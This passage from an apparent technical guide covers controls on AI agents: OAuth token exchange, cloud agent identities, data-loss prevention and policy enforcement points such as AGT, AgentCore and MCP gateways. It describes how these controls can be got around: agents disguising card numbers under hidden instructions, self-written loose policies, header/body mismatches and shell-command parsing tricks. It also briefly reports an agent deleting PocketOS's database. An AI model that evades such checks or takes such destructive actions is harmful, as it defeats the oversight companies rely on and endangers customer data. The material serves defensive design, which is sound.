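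### Scopes, token exchange and short-lived credentials

Most of these tokens follow OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets a user give one application access to another service without handing over a password. An authorization server issues an access token, which the application presents with each request. The token lists scopes, which are named permissions such as "read orders" or "create refunds".

An OAuth scope is about as coarse as an IAM action. For example, a "create refunds" scope doesn't limit the refund amount. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets an application request more detailed permissions, if the receiving service can interpret them.

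Another extension, token exchange, handles delegation. On AWS it works roughly like this for a refund:

1. The employee signs in and receives a token that names her.
2. The platform running the agent verifies that token and issues a second one, which ties the employee's identity to the agent's.
3. When the agent needs the refund service, the platform exchanges the token for a narrower one that names both parties and is intended for that service.
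4. The refund service checks the token and decides.

AWS made On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange generally available in April 2026 (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange*, 2026). Users do not have to consent again at each exchange, which is convenient when an agent makes dozens of calls but also means that they may not know which services the agent has used.

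The narrower token limits what a compromised tool can do in the borrowed-login design. If the agent forwards the employee's original token to every tool, a compromised tool can use that token to impersonate the employee to other services. A token made for the refund service should not work at the payroll service.

Temporary credentials expire, so a thief has less time to use them. They do very little to stop an agent from misusing its own valid credentials, because the damage can take only one call, as it did when an agent deleted PocketOS's database.

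### What Google, Microsoft and AWS now offer

All three large cloud providers have introduced identities made for agents.

Google gives each agent an ID in the format of SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying programs, and a certificate that proves the ID. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview*, agent identities differ from service accounts in that, by default, programs do not share them, other accounts cannot impersonate them, and developers cannot create long-lived keys for them. Google also ties an agent's access tokens to its certificate, so someone who steals only a token should not be able to use it. When an agent works for a user, it gets separate OAuth credentials with limited scopes. Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM* announced that agent identities were generally available for agents on its Agent Runtime, while the component that manages these OAuth credentials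 was still in preview.

Microsoft's version, Entra Agent ID, became generally available on 1 May 2026, according to Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026). A company creates agent identities from a blueprint, which holds the credentials. The agents inherit OAuth permissions granted to their blueprint. This saves work when a company runs many similar agents, but one careless grant reaches all of them. Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* warns against using a client secret, which is in effect a password, as the blueprint's credential in production.

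An agent with its own identity can still have broad permissions. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) reports tests that found no restriction on the Azure roles an agent identity could receive, including Owner, one of the most powerful. Microsoft does block certain API permissions for agents.

Rules that target an agent can also fail to cover much of what it does. Microsoft's Conditional Access rules control who can sign in and under what circumstances. According to Entra Diff's *Agent Id*, an independent record of changes to Microsoft's documentation, Conditional Access rules that target agent identities do not apply when an agent acts on behalf of a user, because the user is then the subject of the request. An agent that a company blocks with such a rule could therefore still act on behalf of the company's employees.

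AWS's *Provide identity and credential management for agent applications* treats an agent as a type of workload identity, the kind of identity AWS gives to programs. AWS has separate permissions for obtaining a token with no user, with a user's signed login token, or with just a user ID. A plain user ID carries no signature, so AWS relies on the calling application to supply the right ID. With a signed token, IAM rules can check who issued it and which scopes it has. AWS stores the resulting credentials in a vault and says that only the combination of agent and user that obtained a credential can retrieve it.

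### Putting a Rego policy in the token

None of these identities lets the refund service's token express a limit such as "under $200". *Rego Policy Language for OAuth 2.0 Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues at Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, 2026) proposes to fix this by putting a policy inside the token. It argues that static scopes suit agents badly because nobody knows in advance which steps an agent will take. A scope broad enough to avoid repeatedly interrupting the agent's work gives it too much power.

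Under the proposal, the agent requests a token from the authorization server. The request includes a Rego policy that the agent proposes to follow and a plain list of the actions and web addresses involved. The server checks that the policy is valid Rego and contains no dangerous operations, such as calls to other websites. It also compares the plain list with what the agent is registered to do, and may ask the user for consent. It then issues a token that contains the approved policy.

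The refund service checks every request, including the amount, against that policy. It refuses the call if the result is false or undefined, or if the engine fails, so forgetting the `default allow := false` line would do no harm here. A refusal can include a machine-readable description of the authorization the agent would need, such as a maximum amount or the user's confirmation, and the agent can then request a new token.

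The weak point is that the agent writes its own limits. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious agent could submit a policy that looks strict but, for instance through negation, leaves an opening like the one in the earlier refund policy when the order age was missing. The server may not detect the opening, because the proposal lets it approve a request based on the plain list without analyzing the Rego.

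Exchanging tokens makes this worse. The server should check that the new policy allows no more than the old one. No algorithm can do this for all Rego policies, so the draft lets the server compare the plain lists as an approximation. An agent with a $200 limit could request a token with a $2,000 limit for the same action at the same address, and the server would find no difference between the lists.

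For predictable work such as refunds, it seems much better for the company to write the policy and register it in advance, which the draft also permits. Cedar would help because a solver can compare Cedar policies. An older draft, *Cedar Profile for OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, proposes carrying them in the same OAuth field.

The Rego proposal is far from being a standard. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. The IETF's page for version 00, dated 9 June 2026, lists it as an individual draft and shows no adoption by a working group. That version expires on 11 December 2026.

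### What a credential leaves open

Suppose the employee asks the agent to resolve one complaint, about the broken blender. The agent has its own identity, and its token names the employee, expires soon and allows refunds under $200. That token would also let the agent refund $150 on every other recent order in the queue. Those refunds would pass every check described so far, although the employee asked for only one refund.

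Millstone and colleagues describe the general problem as a credential that covers "what is reachable, not what belongs to this assignment". In their example, someone asks an agent to summarize the issues in one engineering project, but the agent's credential can read many projects. The service that stores the issues would therefore let the agent read the wrong project. They accept that scopes, detailed authorization requests and token exchange help when the authorization service knows the assignment and every service behind it enforces the result.

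In the blender example, the application has the order number before the agent starts, so it could request a token for that order alone, and the refund service could reject refunds for any other order. This takes some engineering for each kind of task but isn't difficult in principle. This approach doesn't work when the employee types "sort out this morning's complaints", because which orders deserve a refund then depends on what the agent finds in the messages, and nobody can write that into a credential beforehand.

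## What can data-loss-prevention rules stop?

The retailer's agent has to read customers' emails and send replies. A permission rule that allows both would also let it copy a customer's card number from one email into another, because the rule doesn't check what the text contains. Data-loss prevention (DLP) software searches messages and files for sensitive content, then logs, blocks or masks what it finds. Companies first used it to stop employees from leaking data, and some now apply it to agents.

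### How DLP finds sensitive content

The simplest method is to look for a pattern. Microsoft's *Learn about sensitive information types* describes the patterns in Purview, Microsoft's suite of data-security tools. A pattern for US Social Security numbers, for example, matches nine digits. Other numbers can also have nine digits, so the software looks for supporting evidence nearby, such as a date of birth or the words "Social Security Number".

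Card numbers are easier to recognize because they contain a check digit. The card issuer sets the last digit so that the whole number passes the Luhn check, a small calculation that catches typing mistakes. Take 5555 5555 5555 4444, a number that payment companies use only for testing:

1. Starting from the right, double every second digit. Each 5 in those positions becomes 10 and each 4 becomes 8.
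2. Subtract 9 from any result above 9, so 10 becomes 1.
3. Add up all the digits, including the ones that did not change.
4. Accept the number if the total is a multiple of 10.

```
number           5 5 5 5   5 5 5 5   5 5 5 5   4 4 4 4
after step 2     1 5 1 5   1 5 1 5   1 5 1 5   8 4 8 4
total            12      + 12      + 12      + 24      = 60
```

Changing any single digit of a valid card number makes the check fail. But a random number passes one time in ten, because exactly one of the ten possible last digits is valid for any preceding digits. Some order and tracking numbers will therefore look like valid card numbers.

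Purview handles this by giving each match a confidence level. According to Microsoft's *Credit card number*, a card-like number of 14 to 19 digits that passes the Luhn check is a low-confidence match. It becomes a high-confidence match if a card-related word, such as "Visa", or an expiration date appears within 300 characters. The test number above would not qualify even then, because Purview ignores reserved numbers. The card-related words also include "transaction number" and "reference number", so a retailer that prints long reference numbers in its emails could get high-confidence false alarms.

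The low, medium and high levels have values of 65, 75 and 85, which reflect the amount of supporting evidence, not the percentage of matches that are real card numbers. The high setting gives the fewest false alarms but misses the most card numbers, such as one deep in a spreadsheet column whose heading is more than 300 characters away.

Patterns are little use for detecting customer account numbers that have no distinctive format. Exact data matching handles these by flagging only values that appear in a table the company has uploaded from its own records, as Microsoft's *Implement Exact Data Match for precise matching* explains. This removes most accidental matches, but the company needs to update the table regularly, or the software will miss the account numbers of customers who joined after the last update.

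For content with no fixed values, such as a contract, companies can use a trained classifier, a machine-learning model that learns from examples of the documents it should find. They can also use sensitivity labels, which are tags such as "Highly Confidential" that a person or an automatic rule attaches to a file or email. A DLP rule that uses labels reads only the tag, so it works on any subject as long as the file or email is labeled correctly.

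### Logging, warning, blocking and masking

When a rule matches, the software can log the event and let the content through, warn the user, block the content, or mask the sensitive part, for instance by showing only the last four digits of a card number. Companies often tie the response to the confidence level. Practical 365's *New Interface and New Capabilities Make It Easier to Manage Sensitive Information* gives the example of a rule that blocks an email at high confidence and only warns the sender at lower levels.

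Data-loss-prevention warnings work better for people than for agents. An employee who pastes a card number into ChatGPT may see a warning, realize the mistake and stop, or override it because the number is fake. When an agent makes a tool call, there may be nobody to warn. The application could return the warning to the model, but a model under an attacker's influence might continue anyway. The company therefore has to decide in advance whether to block uncertain matches or let them through. This makes false alarms more disruptive than they are with human users, who can override them.

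### Where DLP can check an agent

Text enters and leaves an agent at several points, and a check can sit at any of them:

| Place | Example | Effect of a check there |
|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | An employee pastes in a complaint that includes a card number | The model never reads the number |
| Retrieved documents | The agent searches company files and finds a confidential price list | The model never reads the list |
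| Tool arguments | The agent writes the card number into an outgoing email | The number stays inside the company, though the model has read it |
| Tool results | The order lookup returns the customer's full record | The model never reads the fields that the check removes |
| Final answer | The agent repeats the card number to the employee | The employee does not see it, but earlier tool calls have already run |

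Removing a value before the model reads it is much stronger than hiding it in the answer. Suppose the order lookup returns the customer's full card number. If the application strips it from the result, the model cannot copy it from there into a later email or tool call, whatever a hidden instruction tells it to do. If a filter only masks the number in the final answer, the agent may already have written it into a support ticket two steps earlier. The model could also spell the number out in words, and a filter that looks for digits would miss it. (A later section gives measurements of both methods.)

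The agent sometimes needs the removed value to do its job. In that case, the system can give the model a placeholder, such as `card_1`, and let the payment tool swap in the real number after the model has written the call. The model can then use the card without knowing its number. Only the payment tool should be able to make the swap, since otherwise an attacker could get the agent to send `card_1` to a tool that reveals the number.

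### What Purview covers

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, has some of the widest coverage. According to Microsoft, a DLP rule can stop Copilot from answering a prompt that contains, say, a passport number. It can also stop Copilot from sending the prompt's contents to a web search while still letting it answer from internal files. Finally, it can keep Copilot from using files and emails with certain labels in its answer. Copilot does not read the content of these items, but they can still appear among the citations, so a file name could reveal sensitive information.

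*Things to Know About Microsoft Purview* (Hoitingh, 2026), a practitioner's monthly series, reports that these rules now also cover Cowork, Microsoft's agentic assistant. *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages* (Redmond, 2026) shows that when a rule keeps a file out of an answer, Copilot Chat displays a notice that the answer omits some relevant content because of company policy.

Prompt rules check only the text that the user types, so an employee whose prompt Copilot refuses can put the same text in a file and attach it. This gap was still open at the start of December 2026, according to Hoitingh's *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026* (2026). Microsoft announced attachment scanning at its Ignite conference in November, and most features announced there reach public preview in January 2027.

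Coverage of other agents varies a great deal. Microsoft's *Map Purview capabilities to agent types* and Microsoft's pages on the individual products list the following:

| Agent | What a DLP rule can do |
|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, Copilot Chat, Cowork | Refuse prompts, block web searches, withhold labeled files and emails |
| Agents in Agent 365 | Block or log what passes between the agent and people in Teams, email, SharePoint and OneDrive |
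| Agents built in Copilot Studio | Withhold labeled content stored in SharePoint or OneDrive |
| Agents built in Foundry, and other custom agents registered with Entra | Block prompts that contain sensitive data |
| Security Copilot, Copilot in Fabric, Facilitator, ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude Enterprise | Nothing |

The summary ratings can be misleading. Microsoft rates coverage of custom agents registered with Entra, its identity system, as "Full" in its matrix, but its detailed page lists only rules that block prompts. Claude Enterprise gained several Purview features in autumn 2026, including classification and legal search, but Hoitingh points out that it still lacks labels and DLP, so Purview can record a leak but not prevent one.

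For agents built in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for developers, the rules apply only to calls that identify a user. Purview only records other calls, which could include those from a nightly job that runs under its own account. Developers can make the rules apply to these calls by adding a user to each one.

Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing agents, audits an agent's tool calls and its messages to other agents, but Microsoft lists only exchanges between agents and people under DLP. If an agent copies customer data into an outside sales system through a tool call, the company can find the call in its audit log afterwards, but none of the listed DLP actions would have blocked it. To block such calls, a company would also need the rules for tool calls described in earlier sections.

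### Agents that no policy includes

In Agent 365, a DLP policy that covers only a company's staff does not cover their agents. Microsoft's *Configure agent-specific data protection controls* warns that policies scoped only to users and groups "silently exclude agent instances". An instance is one deployed copy of an agent. An administrator has to add each instance to the policy, or put the instances in a security group and add the group.

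The omission is hard to notice. A new employee usually falls under existing policies through group membership, but Microsoft's *Understand how agents change your data security posture* explains that new agents are not covered automatically. An agent outside a policy's scope also doesn't appear in the DLP activity reports, so its record looks the same as that of an agent that never broke a rule. Microsoft suggests checking that every active agent generates some events, which could be a lot of work. According to Microsoft (2026), organizations registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 between May and November 2026, although that figure does not show how many lack a policy.

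Encryption, by contrast, blocks agents by default. Some labels encrypt files, and even a label that gives everyone in the organization access excludes agent instances until an administrator names them. An agent that administrators overlook therefore escapes the DLP policy but cannot open these encrypted files.

Even when the policy includes the agent, a block in Agent 365 can cause trouble because the agent instance is not notified. The agent might mark a customer's complaint as resolved even though its email to the customer was never sent. Microsoft tells the agent's owner to watch the alerts and work out how each block affected the rest of the task. AWS's gateway, by contrast, returns a refusal that the model can read.

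### Labels that do not carry over

New content from Agent 365 does not inherit labels from its sources. If an agent summarizes a price list labeled "Highly Confidential", the summary has no label, so a Copilot rule that withholds "Highly Confidential" files would withhold the price list but not the summary. A pattern rule on outgoing email would still catch a card number in the summary, but probably not a paragraph about prices.

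Microsoft's products differ in how they label new content. Microsoft says that when an agent built with Copilot Studio creates Word or PowerPoint content, that content gets the highest-priority label among its sources. This is safer, but it can give a harmless document a strict label because one of its sources had one. A later section covers systems that track labels through every copy.

Microsoft's documentation described both the missing inheritance and the scoping gap in Agent 365 as of June 2026. Since Microsoft changes these products almost monthly, a company should test them itself. It could check the label on a test agent's summary of a labeled file, then see whether the DLP policy catches a fake customer record that the agent emails.

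### What content matching misses

Unlabeled files are the most common problem. Copilot's rules for stored files work by label, so they don't keep a confidential file out of an answer if nobody has labeled it. Automatic labeling helps, but Hoitingh gives a limit of 500,000 SharePoint and OneDrive files a day for each organization, so a company with 20 million unlabeled files would need at least 40 days. Microsoft also plans to keep files and emails out of Cowork's answers if Purview has classified them as sensitive, even without a label. WindowsForum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) gives January 2027 as the release date.

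False alarms limit how strict the rules can be. Cisco gives the example of a company whose nine-digit internal account IDs look like Social Security numbers. Cisco's DLP product lets administrators exclude known harmless values. Microsoft instead suggests requiring five to ten high-confidence matches, or 20 or more low-confidence matches, before a rule acts. Such a threshold makes sense for catching an employee who emails out a customer database, but it would miss an agent that sends one card number in each of ten emails, because each email would fall below it. A rule that counted matches across emails would need a record of the agent's earlier actions.

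A language model also makes it easy to disguise data. A hidden instruction could tell the agent to write a card number in words, put a letter between the digits or translate a confidential memo into French. A person could do this by hand, but an agent can do it for thousands of records. Pattern matching would miss the altered numbers unless someone had anticipated the disguise. A trained classifier is more likely to catch the translated memo because it doesn't need exact words, but it can also miss confidential text or flag harmless text. DLP rules are therefore good at catching accidental leaks but much weaker against an attacker who controls what the agent writes.

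A filter that checks each of an agent's answers separately can miss secrets that someone could infer by combining them. Suppose an employee asks for a team's total monthly payroll in March and April, and the agent answers $52,000 and $58,000. If the only change was that one person joined, the new colleague earns $6,000 a month. The filter would allow both answers because neither total looks like personal data. Stricter patterns would not help, so the company would have to restrict who can get payroll totals for small teams.

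## Where is the check made, and what do the first products enforce?

The retailer's rules about refund amounts and card numbers have no effect until a program intercepts the agent's call and requests a decision. This program, called the enforcement point, can run inside the agent's own process, on a gateway between the agent and its tools, or around the environment in which the agent's code runs. Each location covers only some of the agent's actions.

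To find out what a check at a given location misses, the retailer could list every route by which the agent might pay out money. The obvious route is the refund tool, but the agent may also have a tool that runs shell commands, and a one-line command can contact the payment system directly. The agent might also hand the job to a second agent that the check doesn't cover, or a developer may have left the payment system's password in a settings file that the agent can read. Complete mediation requires the check to cover all of these routes and the responses that come back. In the design by Millstone and colleagues, every response returns through the enforcement point, because a tool result can carry a secret or a hidden instruction to the model.

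### Allow, deny, alter or hold

An enforcement point can let a call through, refuse it, change it, or hold it until a person decides.

Changing a call works best when the agent is reading data. If the agent requests every order in the database, a system like the one Millstone and colleagues describe can narrow the query to one customer, cap the number of records, and remove card numbers before the model reads the results. The same system can change the arguments of a call that writes data, which seems riskier. If the enforcement point cut a $750 refund to $199 without notifying the model, the model might still tell the customer to expect $750. Refusing the call would cause less confusion.

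Designers disagree about how much a refusal should tell the model. *Policy-Based Tool Approvals* describes a package that connects AI SDK, a TypeScript library for building agents, to OPA. When a rule denies a call, the package can give the model the rule author's reason, so the model can try something permitted instead. Millstone and colleagues return only a generic failure that doesn't name the rule. A reason helps an agent recover from a denied call, but it also helps an attacker, since a model told about the $200 limit can propose $199. The retailer could reasonably explain limits that customers already know, such as a 90-day returns window, and withhold the rest.

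### Inside the agent's process

An in-process check is a function that runs just before the agent's framework (the library used to build the agent) executes a tool. Adding one can take only a few lines of code.

Microsoft released its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit (AGT) on 2 April 2026. It attaches to existing hooks in frameworks such as LangChain and CrewAI, and checks each tool call and each message between agents against rules written in Rego, Cedar or YAML. According to Microsoft, AGT also scans tool descriptions for hidden instructions before the model reads them. Microsoft labels the toolkit a public preview, so new versions may break code that depends on it.

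Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* claims that the policy engine adds less than 0.1 milliseconds per action. It also claims that the toolkit is the first to address all ten risks on the AI agent list from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance. The speed claim is plausible, but Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* explains that the figure covers only the time to evaluate rules, and that a governed message between agents on different machines takes 5 to 50 milliseconds.

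The coverage claim is harder to accept, because "address" evidently means that AGT has some feature related to each risk. The launch announcement lists a "semantic intent classifier" for goal hijacking, one of the ten risks, but the limitations page states that AGT does not detect hidden instructions that corrupt an agent's reasoning. AGT also does not detect when actions that are harmless on their own become harmful together. If the rules let an agent read the customer database and post to Slack, it can post the customer list to a public channel.

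Independent evidence on AGT is thin. Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a consultancy's review, found no cited production deployments and a code base that depends heavily on one maintainer. It also reports that outside security testers examined the code and published 15 ways to bypass the checks, although they considered the architecture sound on paper. Rubinlake recommends a trial on one non-critical agent and advises companies to assume the bypasses work until they have tested the version they use, which seems right for software this young.

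AGT also shows that a check can fail closed, meaning it refuses the call when something goes wrong, and still leave an agent unrestricted. AGT refuses a call when a rule raises an error during evaluation, but it allows every call if nobody has loaded any rules. Microsoft describes a developer who adds the toolkit and forgets to load the policy files, after which the dashboard displays "governed" while the agent runs without limits. A strict mode avoids this by denying every call that no rule permits. Failing closed also means that an outage at the policy engine stops every agent that depends on it, though for refunds a delay is usually better than an unchecked payment.

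On 2 June 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced the Agent Control Specification (ACS), which is to become the policy layer of AGT 5.0. It tries to solve a different problem. Each framework has its own hooks, so a company with several frameworks has to write the same rule several times. ACS defines eight standard points at which an application can request a decision. A retailer might use them like this:

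| When the application asks | What the retailer could check |
|---|---|
| The agent starts | The agent is running with the approved configuration |
| A user's message arrives | The message contains no card number |
| Before a call to the model | The collected text includes no confidential price list |
| After the model responds | The response proposes no forbidden action |
| Before a tool runs | The refund is below $200 |
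| After a tool runs | The order record contains no card number |
| Before the final answer | The reply reveals nothing about another customer |
| The agent shuts down | The log has the session's total refunds |

ACS keeps no record between these checks, so the application sends a snapshot of everything the rule might need, such as the user's role and earlier tool calls. ACS passes the snapshot to the policy engine in a standard form. The application can also add results from DLP software or a classifier. The decision is allow, warn, deny or escalate, and it can include an instruction to redact something. In Microsoft's example, a single Rego rule blocks an email agent's messages to outside recipients. The same files produce the same decision in Python and Node programs.

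However, ACS only makes decisions. Microsoft's tutorial states that the enforcement point is the application or its adapter, which has to carry them out. If the application requests a decision and then runs the tool regardless, the decision has no effect. Rules also cannot take into account facts that the application leaves out of the snapshot.

AI SDK's package is simpler. Before each tool runs, it sends OPA the tool's name, its arguments and the conversation so far, and a Rego rule returns "allow", "deny" or "requires approval". OPA can run inside the application or as a separate server. The package denies the call if OPA fails, but if no rule matches, it allows the call unless the policy's author sets a default denial. For development, the package also offers a setup function that switches off checking when no policy file exists. If that function were used in production, one missing setting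 would leave every tool call unchecked.

All three products run a check only where the application calls it, so a tool that can perform many different actions is hard to govern. Suppose the rules forbid `git push`, which uploads code, but the agent has a shell tool. AI SDK suggests parsing each shell command into a program and its arguments, then applying the rule to them. Its sample code splits the command at the spaces, so `git push` becomes `git` and `push`, which a rule can block. But in `cd shop && git push` the program appears to be `cd`, so a rule about `git` would not match. AI SDK therefore advises developers to deny any command they cannot reduce to one clear action. It also recommends a sandbox for tools that may do more than their arguments describe.

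### At a gateway

A gateway checks calls on the network. It works with agents built on any framework, and a security team can run it without changing the agents' code, so a developer can't disable the rules by forgetting to load them. The gateway can also hold the passwords for the systems behind it, as in Millstone and colleagues' design. An agent that bypasses such a gateway may still reach a payment system, but it has no password to log in with.

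AWS previewed Policy, a feature of its agent platform Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, in December 2025. Policy became generally available in thirteen regions on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Administrators attach Cedar policies to a gateway, which checks each request as in the earlier example of the $750 refund. AWS also accepts Dogwood, a language for rules that depend on earlier actions (a later section covers it).

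AgentCore's policy checks cover only calls that reach the gateway, although AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* promises reliable enforcement however developers build the agent. A function inside the agent's program can edit a local file without crossing the network, so the gateway never checks that edit. The overview does not explain what happens to calls when the policy engine is down, and a company should find out before relying on the product.

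Google's Agent Gateway covers traffic from users to agents and from agents to tools, models and other agents. According to Google Cloud's *Govern your agents*, the gateway uses a registry of approved destinations and blocks every connection unless an access policy allows it. Google's Model Armor can scan prompts and tool results for injected instructions and sensitive data, and other policies can cap how much text agents send to models. Google also accepts rules in plain language, which involve a different kind of check covered in a later section.

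Google's access policies link an agent's identity to the tools it may reach, so a limit on refund amounts would probably need a custom engine. Google supports this by letting its gateway pass the decision to an outside system. Companies can extend the gateway to Kubernetes clusters outside Google Cloud, but that feature is in limited preview.

### What the MCP revision of July 2026 adds

MCP has no built-in step that decides whether a call may go ahead, so gateways have had to add one. Until recently, they also had to open and parse the body of each request to find out which tool the agent was calling. The revision that Model Context Protocol (2026) published on 28 July 2026 puts this information in the headers, the labeled lines that precede the body of a web request. A $750 refund might look like this, leaving out the opening line and some required fields:

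```http
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: process_refund
Mcp-Param-Amount-Cents: 75000
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "process_refund",
            "arguments": {"order_id": "12346",
                          "amount_cents": 75000}}}
```

The first `Mcp-` line gives the type of request and the second gives the tool. Both are now mandatory for tool calls over the web. The third contains the refund amount, which the refund tool's author marked for copying into a header. Only text, whole numbers and true-or-false values can be copied this way, so the amount is in cents.

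Ordinary network equipment can act on headers, which makes some rules much easier to enforce. *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28* (Körbächer, 2026) gives the example of a security team that wants to limit each customer organization to ten database queries a minute. A gateway can now count the queries using headers, whereas before it had to parse every request.

But the program that makes the request writes both the headers and the body, and can make them differ. Posta (2026), in *MCP goes stateless with headers. Do you need an MCP-native data plane?*, describes a request whose header names a harmless tool while the body calls a forbidden one. A gateway that reads only headers would let it through. Posta writes for the open-source project agentgateway, which reads the body and rejects such a request, so he has an interest in the point, but the standard also requires any server that processes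 the body to reject a request whose headers don't match it. A gateway that doesn't read the body therefore relies on every tool server behind it to make that comparison.

The revision's announcement slightly overstates what gateways can do when it says they can "authorize on headers directly". The detailed Model Context Protocol specification forbids treating argument values in headers as trusted input for security decisions. It also warns that gateways should check the protocol version, because servers that follow an older version don't have to compare headers with the body. Körbächer recommends rejecting requests that use an older version or sending them to a gateway that reads the body. For the retailer, headers are good enough to limit how often an agent calls the refund tool, but the gateway should read the body before it approves an amount.

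### Around the code the agent runs

Some agents write and run their own scripts, and a script's actions are hard to predict at a tool-call hook or a gateway. An alternative is to check each operation as the script attempts it.

AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* presents an open-source program, Rex, that works this way. The agent writes a script in Rhai, a small language that cannot reach files or other parts of the machine by itself. The script can only use operations that Rex provides, such as reading or writing a file, and Rex checks each operation against a Cedar policy before performing it. In AWS's demonstration, the policy permits opening and reading files, but the script tries to create one. Rex does not create the file and returns a "permission denied" error that names the operation and the file.

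Because Rex doesn't have to interpret the text of the script, the trick with `cd shop && git push` wouldn't help an attacker. But Rex authorizes operations one at a time, so a script can fail halfway. If a policy lets a script stop a service but not restart it, the policy can cause an outage even when it works as written. Policy authors need to permit or forbid such pairs of operations together.

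Rex covers only the scripts it runs. If the agent also has an ordinary shell on the same machine, it can use that shell to bypass Rex. A rule about files also doesn't cover refunds, so the retailer would need Rex in addition to a check on tool calls.

The table compares the six products:

| Product | What it checks | Rules | Default and failure | Main ways around it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
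| Agent Governance Toolkit | Tool calls and messages between agents | YAML, Rego, Cedar | Allows everything if it has no rules, except in strict mode; denies on errors | Actions outside the framework's hooks | Public preview |
| Agent Control Specification | Eight points in the agent's loop | Rego | Denies on errors | An application that ignores the decision or omits facts | Public preview |
| AI SDK's OPA package | Tool calls in AI SDK applications | Rego | Allows calls that no rule matches; denies on errors | Shell commands and other broad tools | Available as a package |
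| AgentCore Policy | Calls through AWS's gateway | Cedar, Dogwood | Denies calls that no rule permits; AWS's overview doesn't cover engine failure | Direct connections, local functions | Generally available since March 2026 |
| Agent Gateway | Traffic through Google's gateway | Access policies, plain language, custom engines | Blocks connections that no policy grants; Google's overview doesn't cover engine failure | Direct connections, local functions | Version for other clouds in limited preview |
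| Rex | Operations in Rhai scripts | Cedar | Returns an error for operations that no rule permits | Any other shell or program on the machine | Open source |

Most companies will need more than one of these. Frontier's *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026), an analyst's assessment of 23 products from public documents, warns that a product can keep an inventory of AI across a whole company yet control only part of it, so a long list of agents on a dashboard doesn't prove that their actions are covered. The retailer can test coverage by having a test agent attempt a forbidden refund by every route on its list.

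### Why the check needs typed data

A policy engine can compare a refund with $200 only if it can find the amount and treat it as a number. It gets this information from the tool's schema, which describes the fields the tool accepts and their types. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 2,766 tools from 195 randomly selected servers and found no fatal error in any input schema.

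Schemas for results are much rarer. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) counted 1,856 MCP tools. All of them described their input, but only 234 (about 13%) described their output. If the order lookup declares a `card_number` field, the retailer can write a rule that removes it. If the lookup returns a block of text, the enforcement point has to search for anything that looks like a card number, and such pattern matching makes errors. Millstone and colleagues guarantee that removing a field keeps its value out of the model's context for that call, but they offer text masking only as a best effort.

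Many tools also lack safety annotations, which are optional hints from the tool's author, such as that the tool only reads data. In the random sample, 58.8% of tools had none, and each server had annotations on either all its tools or none. A rule such as "hold every tool call that can delete data" would therefore miss many tools if it relied on annotations. Annotations may also be wrong, and a malicious author can label a dangerous tool as harmless. A company is better off keeping its own list of which tools change data.

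A schema can describe a tool's inputs accurately and still give a policy nothing useful to check. A shell tool, for example, may declare a single text input named `command`, which allows any command. The retailer gets much more control from a refund tool with separate fields for the order and the amount than from a general tool that sends any request to the payment system. The July revision of MCP supports more detailed schemas, including fields that are required only in certain cases, but this doesn't help if the tool itself is too general.

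### Hiding forbidden tools

The enforcement point can also act before the model proposes anything, by removing forbidden tools from the list the model receives. The trainee's agent would then get a list without the refund tool. Posta points out that without this filtering, an agent with access to 2 tools out of 100 may keep trying the other 98. A shorter list also leaves less text for the model to process, according to AI SDK. If AI SDK's filter fails, the model gets no tools.

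Hiding a tool does not block calls to it. The model might still call the tool if its name appears in an old document or an attacker's message, and a server that accepts the call will run it. Millstone and colleagues therefore insist on checking the call even if the tool is hidden. Agentgateway hides forbidden tools and also checks calls. It answers a forbidden call with "unknown tool" so that an attacker can't confirm that the tool exists. It sends this answer as an MCP error, which the agent can read. Posta warns that a bare web error can make the agent's software drop the connection.

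A filter also can't limit a tool's arguments. An employee who may refund up to $150 needs the refund tool on the list, so only a check on the actual call can stop a $750 refund.

The July revision makes a new filtering error possible. Servers now mark each tool list as public or private, and other programs on the network may store a public list and reuse it for everyone. If a server marks a supervisor's list as public, trainees may receive it. Körbächer recommends treating a wrong mark as a security bug.

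### Holding a call for a person

Some calls are too risky to allow automatically but too useful to forbid. A $750 refund may be correct if the customer bought an expensive machine, so the retailer might hold it for a supervisor to review.

In Millstone and colleagues' design, the enforcement point stores the proposed call and sends nothing to the payment system. The supervisor's decision arrives through a channel that the agent can't read or forge. The approval applies to the stored call and can't change it, so an agent can't get approval for one order and use it for another. If nobody decides in time, the call expires and counts as denied. The team's experiments did not include this kind of lasting human approval, so they provide no evidence of how well it works.

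MCP has a lighter form of confirmation, in which a tool server asks the user a question during a call. Model Context Protocol gives "Delete 3 files?" as an example. Under the July revision, the server answers the first request by asking for input, and the agent's application repeats the original call with the user's answer attached. InfoQ's *MCP Goes Stateless* (2026) notes that approval now takes two requests instead of one open connection, which is easier to run on large systems.

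This is weaker than a separate approval channel because the answer comes back through the agent's application. If the application let the model answer the question, it would produce a valid confirmation with no human involved. The server's notes about the pending call also pass through the application, and Körbächer advises that servers treat them as though an attacker could have changed them. This kind of confirmation is fine for deleting three temporary files, but the retailer should use a channel outside the agent to approve a large refund.

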